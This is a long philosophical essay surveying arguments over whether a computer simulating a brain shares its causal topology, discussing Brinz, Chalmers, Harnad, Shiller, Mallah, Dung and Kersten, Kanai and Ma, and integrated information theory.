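In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also has the target's relevant measurable properties and works by the same relevant causal processes. He thinks the distinction has become more important now that engineers are building neuromorphic chips, with physical components that work somewhat like neurons and synapses.

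Which properties and processes are relevant depends on a scientific model. On Brinz's account, a model consists of some mathematics and an interpretation, which tells us what property each variable stands for and what process makes the variables change. His example is a model of a forest fire on a grid. Each square is empty, contains an unburned tree or contains a burning one. At each step, burning trees set fire to any unburned neighbours and then disappear. Brinz compares three ways of running it:

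- A laptop represents each square by two capacitors, which it charges and discharges according to the rules. Nothing burns, so this is only a simulation.
- Students put candles on a large chessboard, then light them and remove them by following the rules. The candles really burn, but the fire spreads only because the students spread it, so this is still not a duplicate.
- The students arrange matches so that a burning match lights the ones next to it. The fire now spreads by itself, which makes this a duplicate of a forest fire with respect to the model.

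The candles show where Brinz and Chalmers differ. Like the processor in a computer, the students look at the board, apply the rules and change the board. If they do this reliably, whether a candle burns at the next step depends on which of its neighbours are burning now. Chalmers could therefore say that the candles have the same causal topology as the trees in the model. Brinz can accept that these dependencies exist, but he requires heat to carry the influence from one candle to the next.

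To show what a duplicate of a brain would need, Brinz takes a 2008 model of the mammalian cortex and thalamus by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman. It has a million spiking neurons, half a billion synapses and more than two billion equations, and its builders ran it on a cluster of 60 processors. He derives six criteria that a duplicate would have to meet with respect to this model:

1. It contains vast numbers of objects with the measurable properties of neurons, such as the right capacitance, voltage and current, and vast numbers with those of synapses.
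2. The neuron-like objects produce voltage spikes.
3. The system works by transporting ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects change their strength over both short and long periods.
6. The neuron-like and synapse-like objects have the right connections to one another.

Brinz doesn't claim the list is complete. He thinks each criterion, except possibly the last, is met by some existing device, but that no device comes close to meeting all of them.

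An ordinary computer doesn't transport ions or release dopamine when it runs the model. But causal topology leaves out the materials and forces by which neurons affect one another, so most of these criteria aren't directly relevant to whether the simulation preserves it. The main exception is the requirement for the right connections. Spikes and changes in synaptic strength also matter, but only because they affect what other neurons do.

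Brinz's second account of duplication is closer to Chalmers's concerns. It may be enough to duplicate the brain's computations without its biology. In that case the material doesn't matter, and a magnetic circuit can duplicate an electronic one if both output 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the organization of the process still matters, including whether it is serial or parallel and whether its parts interact locally. For instance, a computing machine with one tape doesn't duplicate a machine with two, even if their states correspond perfectly.

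Brinz describes a teaching device that duplicates a very simple neural network. The positions of its wooden levers represent the activity of the neurons, and the strings and pulleys between the levers represent the synapses. He also thinks some analog chips could duplicate small neural networks, if they represent the strength of each synapse by the electrical resistance of a component joining two artificial neurons.

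He thinks a digital computer can't do this. Part of his argument is about how computers encode numbers, which isn't a problem for our network because its units are only on or off. His other reason does apply to our network. Citing a paper by Kohár, he writes that the capacitors for two connected neurons are in "no more causal contact" than those for two unconnected neurons. So even if a stored number counted as a measurable property, the computer would still lack the neural network's structure.

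Brinz is right if causal contact means a physical link that serves only those two neurons, because no two words in the computer, including words 100 and 101, have such a link. But he is wrong if it means that changing one neuron can change the other. Changing A's word between steps can change B's next value, though changing B's word never changes A's. This dependency comes from the running program, which consists of physical states of the memory, so it isn't added by an observer.

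Brinz gives a good reason to say that the simulation has a different architecture from a neural network. To conclude that its causal topology also differs, we would have to count as part of the topology whether influences travel separately and simultaneously. Chalmers's definition includes neither condition. A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) updates all its components at once, but its rules specify only the states before and after each update, not what a machine has to do in between.

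### Hearts, planets and dynamics

Besides the solar system, Harnad uses the example of a heart. He argues that a synthetic heart pumps blood, but a computational model of a heart, however faithful, pumps only symbolic blood. Chalmers can answer this the same way he answers the hurricane objection, because pumping blood is not an organizational invariant.

Harnad also argues that minds confuse people more than hearts do because anyone can see that a simulated heart doesn't pump, but only the thinker can observe thinking. From outside, a computer that behaves like a thinker doesn't seem to lack anything. This may be true of feeling, but it doesn't explain away the similarity between our computer and the relay network, because causal dependence can be observed from outside, just as pumping can. An experimenter can stimulate one neuron and record what another does, or change one word of memory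 and see what happens to the next.

Critics of simulation often cite Harnad, but his objection is not that the processor is shared. He thinks the physical dynamics of computer hardware are irrelevant to cognition, so giving every simulated neuron its own processor would presumably not supply the dynamical property he suspects feeling depends on.

He expects that a robot able to do everything a person can do would have to combine computation with other physical processes. Some would be at its sensors and moving parts, and others would be inside, preserving the spatial shape of what it senses. He doubts that the brain's work divides neatly between a purely computational core and noncomputational senses and muscles. If he is right, a simulated brain connected to a robot body might never match a person's abilities, because it would lack the necessary physical processes. Spreading the same computation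 over more processors would not supply them.

### Slips of paper and merging demons

Chalmers's most direct answer to the shared-processor objection relies on his definition of causal topology, which ignores how the links between parts work. Under this definition, the critic's central processor may just be an unusual way of linking the simulated neurons. But the new links must still preserve the pattern of dependence. In Chalmers's telephone exchange example, one link replaces another, so the example doesn't show what happens when a single mechanism replaces billions of links at once.

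Chalmers comes closer to this case when he discusses Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that the answers seem to come from a Chinese speaker. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers supports the "systems reply", according to which the whole system understands Chinese even though the person inside doesn't.

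Chalmers supposes that the person is simulating a brain neuron by neuron, with a slip of paper for each neuron. The slips never act on one another directly. The person reads some of them, consults the rules and writes on others, as a processor does with words of memory. Chalmers admits that the arrangement is "baroque", but insists that the causal organization is real and physical. To persuade us that the system would have the same experiences as the brain, he describes how we could get from one to the other in small steps:

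1. Replace the neurons one at a time with little demons that do the same causal work.
2. Replace two neighbouring demons with one that does the work of both.
3. Go on merging demons until only one is left. It maintains the same organization among marks on paper, or in its own head if it has memorised the calculations.

Even the first step is open to dispute. Brinz quotes Chirimuuta's view that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate, well beyond the electronic parts that Chalmers imagines. But we can stipulate that the demons have whatever abilities they need, so we can grant this step for the sake of argument. The merging step is the one that bears on a shared processor.

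Suppose three demons run our network, each raising a flag when its unit is on, and then one demon takes over the work of both A and B. It could keep two flags and still consult A's flag when setting B's. But it could also use a single flag with three positions, for "A is on", "only B is on" and "neither is on". C would behave the same, because its next state depends only on whether at least one of A and B is on. The flag doesn't need to show B's value when A is on, because that value then makes no difference to what any unit does next. The flag's next position depends only on its present position and whether C is on.

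C would go on behaving as before indefinitely, but part of the topology would be gone. The original network distinguishes (1,0,0) from (1,1,0), and someone can switch B on or off while leaving A on. With the three-position flag, there would be no separate B to switch. If the demon then took over C as well, no other unit would be left to respond to its work, and it could stop moving flags.

A demon in charge of a whole brain would have to produce the right behaviour, but it could do that by looking up each response in an enormous table of everything the person might ever encounter. Chalmers mentions Block's giant lookup tables as systems that might behave like us without having minds. He therefore needs the last demon to do more than have the same effects on the outside world. It must also keep a separate record for every neuron and update each record from the others, just as each neuron responded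 to signals from other neurons.

Merging the demons therefore preserves causal topology only if we stipulate that it does. Chalmers builds this condition into the story by describing the last demon as maintaining the causal organization, and his slips of paper meet it by having one symbol for every neuron. The story therefore gives us no independent reason to believe that one processor can preserve the topology. To show that it can, we have to examine the slips, or the words of memory, and find that they depend on one another in the right way.

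The condition is less clearly met when the demon memorises everything. We can alter one slip of paper without changing the others, but whether we could do the same to one neuron's value in the demon's memory depends on how its brain stores what it has learned. If all the memories were spread over the same cells, they would lack the separate physical regions that Chalmers ordinarily expects. He says the organization might be present inside the demon's head, but the demon's correct answers don't establish that it is.

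Chalmers also uses the dancing qualia argument again to argue that experience would not change or disappear as the demons merged, but that argument assumes that the organization stays the same. Harnad doubts that it succeeds even on that assumption. If we could switch from the real planets to a computer with the same organization, the planetary movement would stop even though the organization had not changed. He thinks that feeling might stop in the same way. The system would not report the change, because the thought experiment requires it to keep saying that it feels.

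### Having the pattern and having only that pattern

If the records are separate and depend on one another as the neurons did, the machine has the brain's pattern of interaction as well as the processor's pattern of fetching, calculating and storing. This is consistent with Chalmers's view that a system can implement several automata at once. He argues on the same basis that the last demon would not have the experiences of the brain it was simulating, any more than it would have those of an ant that crawled inside its skull.

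Brains also have more than one causal pattern. Neurons contain ion channels and thousands of kinds of molecule, and they depend on blood vessels and glial cells. If extra causal structure disqualified a system from having the topology of a neural network, no brain would have that topology.

The critic therefore has to explain why the computer's extra structure matters more than the brain's. One difference is where that structure lies. If we divide a brain more finely, we mostly find more detail inside each neuron and at the synapses, so the network diagram becomes more complicated but keeps its general shape. Exceptions include chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and reach many cells at once. If we divide the computer more finely, the diagram has the processor in the middle, and the direct connections between simulated neurons disappear. To recover them, we have to follow values through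 the registers from one instruction to the next.

A theory of consciousness could reasonably treat this difference as important. According to integrated information theory (IIT), for example, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware itself. But Chalmers's notion of causal topology requires only that the neuron-level pattern be present, not that it also hold at finer levels of detail. Someone who adds that requirement is using a stricter notion of causal structure and would have to show that minds depend on it.

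## Are the simulated neurons parts of the machine, or parts only under an interpretation?

An anatomist can find a neuron without knowing what it does, because a membrane separates it from its surroundings. To find a simulated neuron in a computer's memory, one has to know the address where the program keeps its values and the code that turns patterns of bits into numbers. Suppose a program stores the voltage of one neuron in the simulated fly in a common 32-bit format. At the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, 32 memory cells hold this pattern:

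```
1 10000100 10100000000000000000000
```

The first of the 32 bits gives the number's sign, the next eight give a power of two, and the other 23 give the remaining digits. Nothing about the memory cells marks them as a neuron. A program that read the same bits as a whole number would get 3,260,022,784, and another program might treat them as part of a photograph.

If the neurons exist only for someone who knows the code, the tests in which the three-unit program matched the relay network show less than they seemed to, because they assumed that word 100 was unit A.

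### Moving and recoding a neuron

Because of virtual memory, even the address doesn't tell us where the neuron physically is. Shiller (2023) notes in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* that the location can change from one run to the next. The operating system can also copy the contents of word 100 to another chip during a run and update the table that translates addresses. The program then runs as before, but writing a 0 into the old cell no longer affects the network.

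The code can change too. Here are four ways of storing the three-unit network as it goes from (1,0,0) to (0,1,1):

| Method | Memory at (1,0,0) | Memory at (0,1,1) | How to switch A off at (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word per unit | words 100–102 hold 1, 0, 0 | words 100–102 hold 0, 1, 1 | write 0 in word 100 |
| Two sets of words that take turns | words 100–102 hold 1, 0, 0 | words 200–202 hold 0, 1, 1 | write 0 in word 100 (at the next step, A is word 200) |
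| Encryption, with key bits that flip some of the values and change at every step | key 1, 1, 0; words 100–102 hold 0, 1, 0 | key 0, 1, 1; words 100–102 hold 0, 0, 0 | write 1 in word 100 |
| A list of the units that are on | "A" | "B, C" | delete A from the list |

With a suitable program, the network's transition table holds for the machine under every method of encoding the units, and an engineer can switch any unit on or off without disturbing the others. Each unit keeps its role when the encoding changes. Unit A is whatever in the machine responds to C, and affects B and C, as the network requires.

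The methods differ in how closely A corresponds to anything physical. Taking turns avoids the six instructions that copy the new values back, but it moves A to a different word at every step. With encryption, A stays in the same word, but the same voltage can represent "on" at one step and "off" at the next. The correspondence is weakest with the list, because a unit that is off has no bits of its own, and the first entry stands for A at one step and B at the next. Programmers use formats like this to save memory when most values are zero.

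Under a strict reading of Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions, then, the machine would stop implementing the network's CSA if a programmer switched to the list, even though the network would behave exactly as before. Considering the processor as well as the memory may help. Shiller points out that encrypted values must be decrypted before the machine can calculate with them, at the latest inside the processor. The separate values therefore reappear, at least briefly, when the machine uses them.

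### Who chose the code, and what the states do

Searle objected that computation is observer-relative. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), a companion to Kanai and Ma's paper, summarises his argument as the claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because the same physical states allow incompatible readings. It also discusses a recent version by Lerchner, in which one varying voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth, the same music backwards and upside down, or stock-market prices.

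Ma and Kanai accept this about labels but think the argument conflates whether an observer chose the code with whether the coded states have their effects regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Engineers decide which voltages in a transistor count as 1, but whether a voltage opens a gate and drives the next transistor depends on the device, not on their decision.

Suppose we swap the labels for A, so that a 0 in word 100 means "on", but leave the program alone. The rule A′ = C becomes A′ = not C, so C now seems to turn A off instead of on. Both descriptions are true of the machine, and in both, A's next state depends only on C, B's depends on A and C, and C's depends on A and B. These dependencies survive any change of label, so the labels don't create them. We could also relabel the relays, or call a neuron "on" when it is silent, so the freedom to relabel doesn't distinguish computers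 from brains.

Ma and Kanai propose two criteria. First, a property belongs to the system itself only if it stays the same under every relabelling that leaves the dynamics unchanged. Second, the system's variables must constrain one another in ways we can detect by intervening on them. They present the criteria as a further constraint on Chalmers's principle, and as necessary but not sufficient for a computational account of consciousness.

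A critic could reply that deciding what counts as a part or an intervention is also interpretation, which is roughly Lerchner's view. Ma and Kanai answer that a way of dividing a system into parts, unlike a label, can be wrong about the system. If we took word 200 in the original program to be unit A, we would expect writing a 0 there between update steps to affect the network. It would not, because the program overwrites that word before using it.

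This is a good answer to the claim that implementation depends entirely on the observer. But Ma and Kanai concede that theory guides the choice of boundary, variables and interventions, and they claim independence from the observer only after that choice has been made and tested. More than one way of dividing the machine into parts can pass the tests, including some very strange ones.

### The Number Mapper

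Shiller imagines a computer called the Number Mapper, whose processor has three registers. The first holds a number for everything a person is currently perceiving, the second a number for the total state of their brain, and the third a number for their behaviour. The choice of numbers is arbitrary. A table in memory gives, for every pair of perception and brain state, the brain state and behaviour that would follow in a normal human. On each cycle, the processor looks up the numbers in the first two registers and writes the resulting numbers into the second and third.

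We can build a Number Mapper for the three-unit network, which has no inputs or outputs and so needs only one register:

| Network state | (0,0,0) | (0,0,1) | (0,1,0) | (0,1,1) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,1) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the register | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Next number | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the register starts at 2, it goes to 0, then to 6, and stays there. This sequence corresponds to the run from (1,0,0). We can define A as on when the number is 1, 2, 4 or 6, and define B and C similarly. To switch A off, we replace 1 with 7, 2 with 5, 4 with 0 or 6 with 3. If we count these replacements as interventions on A, the machine passes every test that the original program passed.

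Yet no part of the Number Mapper computes A's effect on C. An engineer can remove that effect from the original program by replacing one instruction. In the Number Mapper, the engineer has to change which numbers follow 2 and 6, and can find out which entries to change only by consulting a description of the network.

With more neurons, the table soon becomes impossible to build. A table for the fly's 172,433 neurons would need more than 10⁵¹⁹⁰⁰ entries even if each neuron could only be on or off, and Shiller says that all the matter in the visible universe would not be enough to build one for a human brain. He uses the example because our intuitions about it are clear, and he suspects that ordinary computers are mixed cases that share some of its features. An ordinary simulation of the fly lacks the table's most suspicious feature, because it stores each neuron's voltage separately and calculates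 the effects of the connections.

### Separate parts and natural states

Shiller considers two constraints that would exclude the Number Mapper. Separateness requires that no piece of matter determines the state of more than one part. The Number Mapper violates this because a single register determines the state of every neuron. Naturalness requires that the physical states we group together have something in common besides our grouping them. The register's states for 1, 2, 4 and 6 share no simple physical feature that its other four states lack.

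Separateness is close to Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions, and a brain meets it if the parts are neurons. Shiller is cautious about requiring separateness because we don't know which parts matter. If they are larger units, such as individual memories, the same neurons may belong to several of them, and the requirement would then exclude human brains. A related constraint, that the matter in each part must be connected, could also exclude human brains if a part consisted of neurons in different places.

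A neuron seems to satisfy the naturalness constraint easily, since all spikes are electrically alike. But naturalness comes in degrees. Shiller notes that Chalmers objected to such constraints because any threshold would be vague and consciousness presumably isn't. Shiller thinks functionalists may have to accept that consciousness is vague too.

Computers also do worse on naturalness than one might expect. In the 32-bit format, only three bits differ between the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and the firing threshold of −45. But raising a voltage of −64 millivolts by less than four millionths of a millivolt would flip 24 bits. The number of bits that differ between two voltages therefore doesn't reliably track how far apart the voltages are. Shiller calls this kind of irregularity "disorder" and considers it mild.

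The processor's circuits treat the bits as a number, which makes the problem less serious than it looks. When the program tests whether a neuron should fire, every pattern that encodes a voltage above the threshold gives the same result, however different the patterns are, so the hardware itself groups them together. In the Number Mapper, nothing responds in the same way to 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the grouping exists only in our definition of A. This is a better reason to reject the Number Mapper than its untidy code.

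Separate regions alone don't solve the problem. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, gives the example of a weighing scale with weights that double in size. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms, the pointer can show any whole number from 0 to 7. If we say that the pointer means "prime" at 2, 3, 5 and 7 and "not prime" elsewhere, the scale seems to test whether a binary number is prime. The weights sit in different places, and the result would be right whichever of them we put on. But the scale only adds the weights, and the sorting into prime and not prime comes from how we read the pointer. Chalmers set aside his own example of this problem, the system that copies ever longer strings, partly because nobody could keep it running, but that reason doesn't apply to a weighing scale.

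Mallah replaces the requirement of separate regions with two rules about information:

- the physical state behind a component must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, beyond what the component's own formal value reveals;
- it must not reveal the present values of the other components.

The scale breaks the first rule, since the pointer shows exactly which weights are on it. The Number Mapper breaks the second, because its register reveals the state of every unit. In the original three-unit program, however, when word 102 holds 1 after an update, we can infer that A or B was on, but not which. And since an engineer can set the words to any of the eight states, the contents of one word don't determine the contents of the other two.

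Without some flexibility, these rules might exclude brains. A neuron's exact voltage can carry traces of earlier inputs that a model with only "firing" and "quiet" leaves out. Mallah therefore lets us divide a continuous quantity into ranges and ignore differences within each range. He also presents the rules as sufficient for independence but not necessary. For instance, if exactly one bit in a grid is on, its row and its column seem to be independent facts, even though both depend on the same bits. One could argue for a similar exception for the list of active units.

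### Shiller's integrity constraints

Shiller returned to the subject in 2024 with a stricter proposal. According to Dung and Kersten's *Implementing artificial consciousness* (2024), he argued that a system must meet three "integrity constraints" to implement a computation, and that conventional computers fail all of them.

The first requirement is that the system's material complexity not be too high, meaning that the states of its parts must not be related too indirectly to the states of its physical components. A company has high material complexity because whether it is solvent depends on contracts, ownership and legal rules. Shiller also imagines an enormous brain whose neurons fire in apparently arbitrary patterns, along with a spreadsheet of rules for reinterpreting those patterns. Under these rules, the activity would exactly mirror that of a human brain, but the rules have no effect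 on the neurons. He finds it implausible that the system would be conscious.

Interpreting a computer's memory to find one simulated neuron may involve following several pointers, translating a virtual address and decoding a number. But the machine itself uses these addresses and codes every time it updates the neuron. Altering the address table would make the simulation go wrong, whereas altering the spreadsheet would do nothing to the enormous brain. The comparison therefore counts against interpretations that a system never uses, not against indirectness itself.

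A brain probably has low material complexity if its parts are neurons. We know less about the states that make up a belief or a mood. Shiller expects these states to correspond fairly directly to patterns of activity, since even a crude brain scan reveals something about them. But a strict limit on complexity would be risky until we know whether they do.

His second constraint is causal integration, which requires parts to play their roles because of their own causal powers. A bomb meets it because its own chemistry makes it explode, but a book does not, because it affects the world only through its readers. This restates the shared-processor objection as a condition on parts, since a stored number has no effect until the processor reads it.

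Neurons satisfy this constraint better than words of memory do, but not perfectly. A transmitter's effect depends on the cell that receives it. Acetylcholine makes skeletal muscle contract but slows the heart, because the two tissues have different receptors. A stored number also has some causal effect, since its charge determines what the processor reads. If causal integration comes in degrees, we need to know how much of it a mind requires, and why.

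Continuity, the third constraint, requires a part to keep its identity over time, independently of its role. Brains easily meet this constraint, because the same neurons last for most of a lifetime even though their molecules change. Computers often fail to meet it, because their data move around in memory and different processors may do the same job at different times.

To support continuity and causal integration, Shiller's 2023 paper describes a machine that takes in a frozen human brain, destroys it, and builds a new frozen brain in the state the old one would have entered next. If someone feeds each new brain back into the machine, the sequence follows the course of a normal mental life, but Shiller's intuition is that none of it is conscious. He thinks the machine resembles a computer that reads old values and writes new ones elsewhere. The example is hard to use as evidence for either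 constraint on its own because the machine violates both. Continuity is also easy to restore, since an engineer could reserve fixed memory cells for each neuron, and Shiller sees no obstacle to this in principle. The continuity constraint would then exclude one way of running a simulation but allow another that behaves identically.

Two of his earlier suggestions raise further problems for present hardware. One is a limit on how fragile a system can be. Changing a single bit of a program can make it crash, while adding or removing one neuron usually makes little difference to a human brain. But in a small nervous system, a single neuron can matter a great deal, such as the giant fibre that triggers a fly's escape jump. A strict limit might therefore exclude some animals.

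His other suggestion, which he calls detachment, concerns machines in which many processors share the work. He imagines a neural network spread over several graphics processors, with a controller that sends each layer's results to whichever processor is free. While one layer is running, the controller hasn't yet determined which processor will run the next. A system that fixed the assignments in advance, as CerebroSim does when it assigns neurons to threads, would largely avoid this. Detachment, like continuity, therefore depends on how engineers organize a machine and isn't a feature of digital hardware as such.

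### A dilemma for strict constraints

Dung and Kersten agree with Shiller that conventional computers fail his three constraints, but argue that we have no good reason to accept the constraints. They use "implementationalism" for the view that the right computation may be enough for consciousness but that conventional computers can't implement it. They think anyone who holds this view faces a dilemma.

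If the constraints apply to computation in general, they imply that laptops don't compute, which is plainly false. If they apply only to the computations involved in consciousness, they seem arbitrary, because someone who grants that computation might be enough for consciousness has no obvious reason to think that implementing a computation works differently in that case. Dung and Kersten compare this to requiring a different relation between parts and whole for wooden houses than for concrete ones. Restricting the constraints to consciousness also gives up one of the main motivations for adding them, since Putnam's rock example supports only a constraint on computation in general.

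They think people who share Shiller's intuitions should simply deny that computation is enough for consciousness. They propose two weaker constraints, both of which conventional computers satisfy. First, the physical medium must be able to vary in enough independent ways to carry the computation, as a transistor must have two stable states to carry a 0 or a 1. Second, the system must be a mechanism whose computation results from the organized activity of its components.

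A defender of strict constraints could try to avoid the dilemma by making those constraints conditions on sharing a causal topology. A laptop would then compute, because its registers and arithmetic unit are stable physical parts, but the neurons in a simulation running on it would not count as parts. This avoids the absurd result that laptops don't compute, and it doesn't single out consciousness. The drawback is that the same reasoning applies to the cells of a spreadsheet, so a laptop would implement its machine code but not the programs that people write for it in other languages.

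Dung and Kersten's own approach may have trouble with unusual brains. They prefer the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation, in which a computing mechanism must have a function, meaning that it contributes to some goal. Shiller worries about making consciousness depend on purposes, which often come from evolution or from a designer. An exact duplicate of a living brain that formed by chance in empty space would have neither an evolutionary history nor a designer. It would be odd if that alone prevented it from having experiences.

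### Intrinsic realization

Kanai and Ma take a position between these two. They agree with Shiller that a mapping can fit a system without reflecting its real organization, but they don't conclude that conventional computers must fail. They distinguish duplication, which requires the original's physical constitution as well as its organization, from external simulation, implementation and intrinsic realization. They think consciousness, if it is computational at all, requires intrinsic realization but not duplication.

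Intrinsic realization depends on a partition, a way of sorting a system's physical states into groups that each count as one formal state. Kanai and Ma call a partition intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

1. Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to the next.
2. Interventions change the transitions between groups in systematic, lawful ways.
3. The structure stays the same if we rename the variables.
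4. What distinguishes the groups is their causal role, whatever meaning anyone gives them.
5. The current group, together with any input and intervention, settles which group comes next.

The three-unit program seems to pass if we read words 100 to 102 between update steps. The processor carries out the transitions, writing to a word has predictable effects, and neither names nor meanings matter. The fifth condition holds too, though it would fail if we read the words after every clock cycle.

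However, the Number Mapper's register passes too if we treat each number as one group, since it implements the network's sequence of whole states. Kanai and Ma want to exclude lookup tables that have no separate counterparts for a brain's components, so they also require that the interventions and measurements possible on one system match those possible on the other. A table has no natural counterpart to "switch A off", but we could still propose the rule that replaces 1 with 7, 2 with 5, 4 with 0 and 6 with 3. To rule this out, they allow only "admissible" interventions, which must reflect the system's own physical organization. That seems right, but they give no precise test of admissibility, and much of Shiller's problem returns here.

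They also require the parts that support a system's counterfactuals to be active in what the system is actually doing, which is how they deal with Maudlin's idle copies. The computer meets this requirement surprisingly well, because the program reads B's value at every update step, even when it is 0, whereas no current flows from B to C in the relay network once it has settled into (1,0,1). It may be less clear whether a brain meets it, because many neurons are silent at any moment. Silent neurons still have a voltage and respond to inputs too weak to make them fire, so they aren't idle like a seized-up machine, but a strict version of the requirement could exclude some of the brain's own connections.

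With these definitions, Kanai and Ma prove a preservation theorem. Let B be a brain, M a machine, and Q a property such as having a certain experience:

```
If M intrinsically realizes B's organization,
and Q depends only on that organization,
then Q(M) = Q(B).
```

They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. In an approximate version, if the two organizations differ by less than *ε* and Q changes by at most *L* per unit of difference, then the values of Q differ by less than *Lε*. The approximate version matters because real simulations never match a brain exactly, but nobody knows how to measure *ε* for a brain or what *L* might be.

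The theorem doesn't establish that experience depends only on intrinsic organization, or that any digital computer realizes a brain's organization. A system may have several intrinsic partitions at different grains, and Kanai and Ma don't say which one matters. They have no general method for extracting the organization from a complicated system, and they work out the mathematics only for systems with finitely many states that change deterministically in discrete steps. They do establish that calling a system a simulation isn't enough to show that it lacks a brain's organization, and that a critic has to identify the missing structure.

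### Refining the principle or giving it up

Kanai and Ma see themselves as refining Chalmers's principle. A constraint refines the principle if a system cannot stop meeting it without some change in how its parts affect one another. Separateness and Mallah's version of it both meet this condition. They concern whether the parts can vary independently, so they help to explain what it means for a system to have interacting parts. Chalmers already accepts a constraint of this kind.

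Chalmers's principle doesn't allow for continuity or causal integration as constraints. When an operating system moves a neuron's data to another chip between update steps, every neuron still depends on the others as before. If the move could end an experience, experience would not be an organizational invariant, and the first step of Chalmers's argument would be false. Causal integration concerns how the parts exert their influence, which causal topology leaves out by definition. Shiller thinks such constraints fit the spirit of functionalism, since parts should have some existence apart from their roles, and that may be true.

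One could reply that moving the data changes the causal topology at a finer grain, where the address table is one of the parts. But at that grain a simulation differs from a brain even if its data never move, so the principle would not apply to any conventional simulation, even one that met Shiller's constraints.

Naturalness is harder to classify because only part of it is a matter of organization. It depends on whether anything in the system responds to a group of states as a group, which is organizational, but also on whether the states are physically alike. Shiller's 2023 paper illustrates what follows if physical likeness matters. He suggests that engineers might encrypt only the parts of a simulated brain that process pain, making it less likely to suffer without changing its behavior. If Chalmers is right, the encryption would make no difference to how it felt. Someone who treats physical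 likeness as a condition on experience has to accept that a simulated person could cry out and sincerely believe they were in pain, yet feel nothing because of the format in which the numbers were stored.

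## Does integrated information theory show that the computer lacks the brain's causal structure?

Shiller and Mallah proposed conditions on what counts as a part of a machine, but neither offered a calculation that identifies the parts. Integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, includes a procedure for calculating which units of a system belong together and how they constrain one another. IIT's proponents have applied this procedure to a small computer and concluded that the computer's causal structure is very different from that of the system it simulates.

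If they mean its causal topology, step 4 of Chalmers's argument fails even for a simulation of four units.

### What the theory measures

IIT begins with features that its proponents think every possible experience has. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) lists five: an experience exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. IIT requires the physical system behind the experience to have a matching feature for each, defined in terms of cause-effect power, the capacity of units to affect one another and be affected in turn.

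Researchers establish cause-effect power by intervention. They set the units to every combination of states and record the probability of each next state in a table. The transition table for the three relays is one such table, with every probability 0 or 1. To evaluate one group of units, researchers count only the effects the group has on itself. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) hold every unit outside the group fixed as a background condition.

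To calculate φₛ, the theory's measure of a group's unity, researchers consider every way to cut the causal links between its parts and find the cut that makes the least difference. φₛ is the size of that difference. It is zero for the three music boxes, because nothing passes between them. It is also zero for a chain in which A affects B, B affects C and nothing runs back, because there are no links from C to A or B to cut. In the relay network, influence crosses every possible division in both directions. A system needs this kind of feedback to score above zero, though feedback alone doesn't guarantee it.

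Many overlapping groups of units in the same system may have a φₛ above zero. Under the exclusion postulate, only the group with the highest φₛ counts, and IIT calls it a complex. The highest φₛ also determines the grain, which is whether the complex consists of microscopic units that change in tiny steps or macro units that each contain several smaller ones and take longer to change. But a macro unit must itself be an integrated whole, so researchers can't treat just any collection of parts as one.

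The postulate comes from the claim that experience is definite. Someone who sees a whole room doesn't also have a separate experience of its left half. Tononi and Koch (2014) apply the same idea to time in *Consciousness*, saying that if each moment of experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds, no faster or slower experiences are superimposed on it.

Once researchers have found a complex, they work out the causes and effects of each subset of its units, and where these overlap. Together these make up the complex's cause-effect structure, and Φ measures its total amount. IIT identifies an experience with such a structure.

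The table covers states that a system may never enter, so IIT faces the same problem as Chalmers over the unused wire from B to C. Its proponents accept that a silent neuron contributes to experience only if it could have fired. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) reports that researchers were still testing this prediction.

### A computer with 117 units

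*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other.

Marshall and colleagues' first target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, and the computer that simulates it needs 117. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation, and the computer's program contains the target's whole transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, uses the current state to pick the next one. Buffers hold this new state until a clock lets the data registers take it in. This process takes eight hardware updates, during which the data registers don't change.

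The two systems are functionally equivalent because the registers go through the same sequence of states as the target, indefinitely, at one-eighth of the speed. This follows from the design, since the program contains the right successor for every state. Their cause-effect structures are nevertheless very different:

| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
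| φₛ of the whole | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | one, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | high for a system of its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The researchers then programmed the computer to simulate a different target, four units called W, X, Y and Z that follow Rule 110, which sets each unit's next value from its own present value and those of its two neighbours. The new target's cause-effect structure is very different from that of PQRS, but the structures in the computer stayed simple and changed little. Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because systems with the same function can differ in structure, and a system's function can change with little change in its structure.

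This computer looks up the next state of the whole network in a table, whereas the three-unit program calculates each unit's next value from the units that affect it. Four on-off units have 16 states, so the table needs 64 bits, and an engineer might have to alter eight of them to remove Q's influence on P. In that respect the machine resembles Shiller's Number Mapper. But it has a separate register for each unit, so the engineer can switch P off without touching Q.

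### Two ways to fill in the table

By Chalmers's definition, the computer implements the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) for PQRS. If someone sets the four data registers to any of the 16 states at the start of a cycle, they will hold the correct next state eight updates later. The registers are in separate places, and each is independent of the other three.

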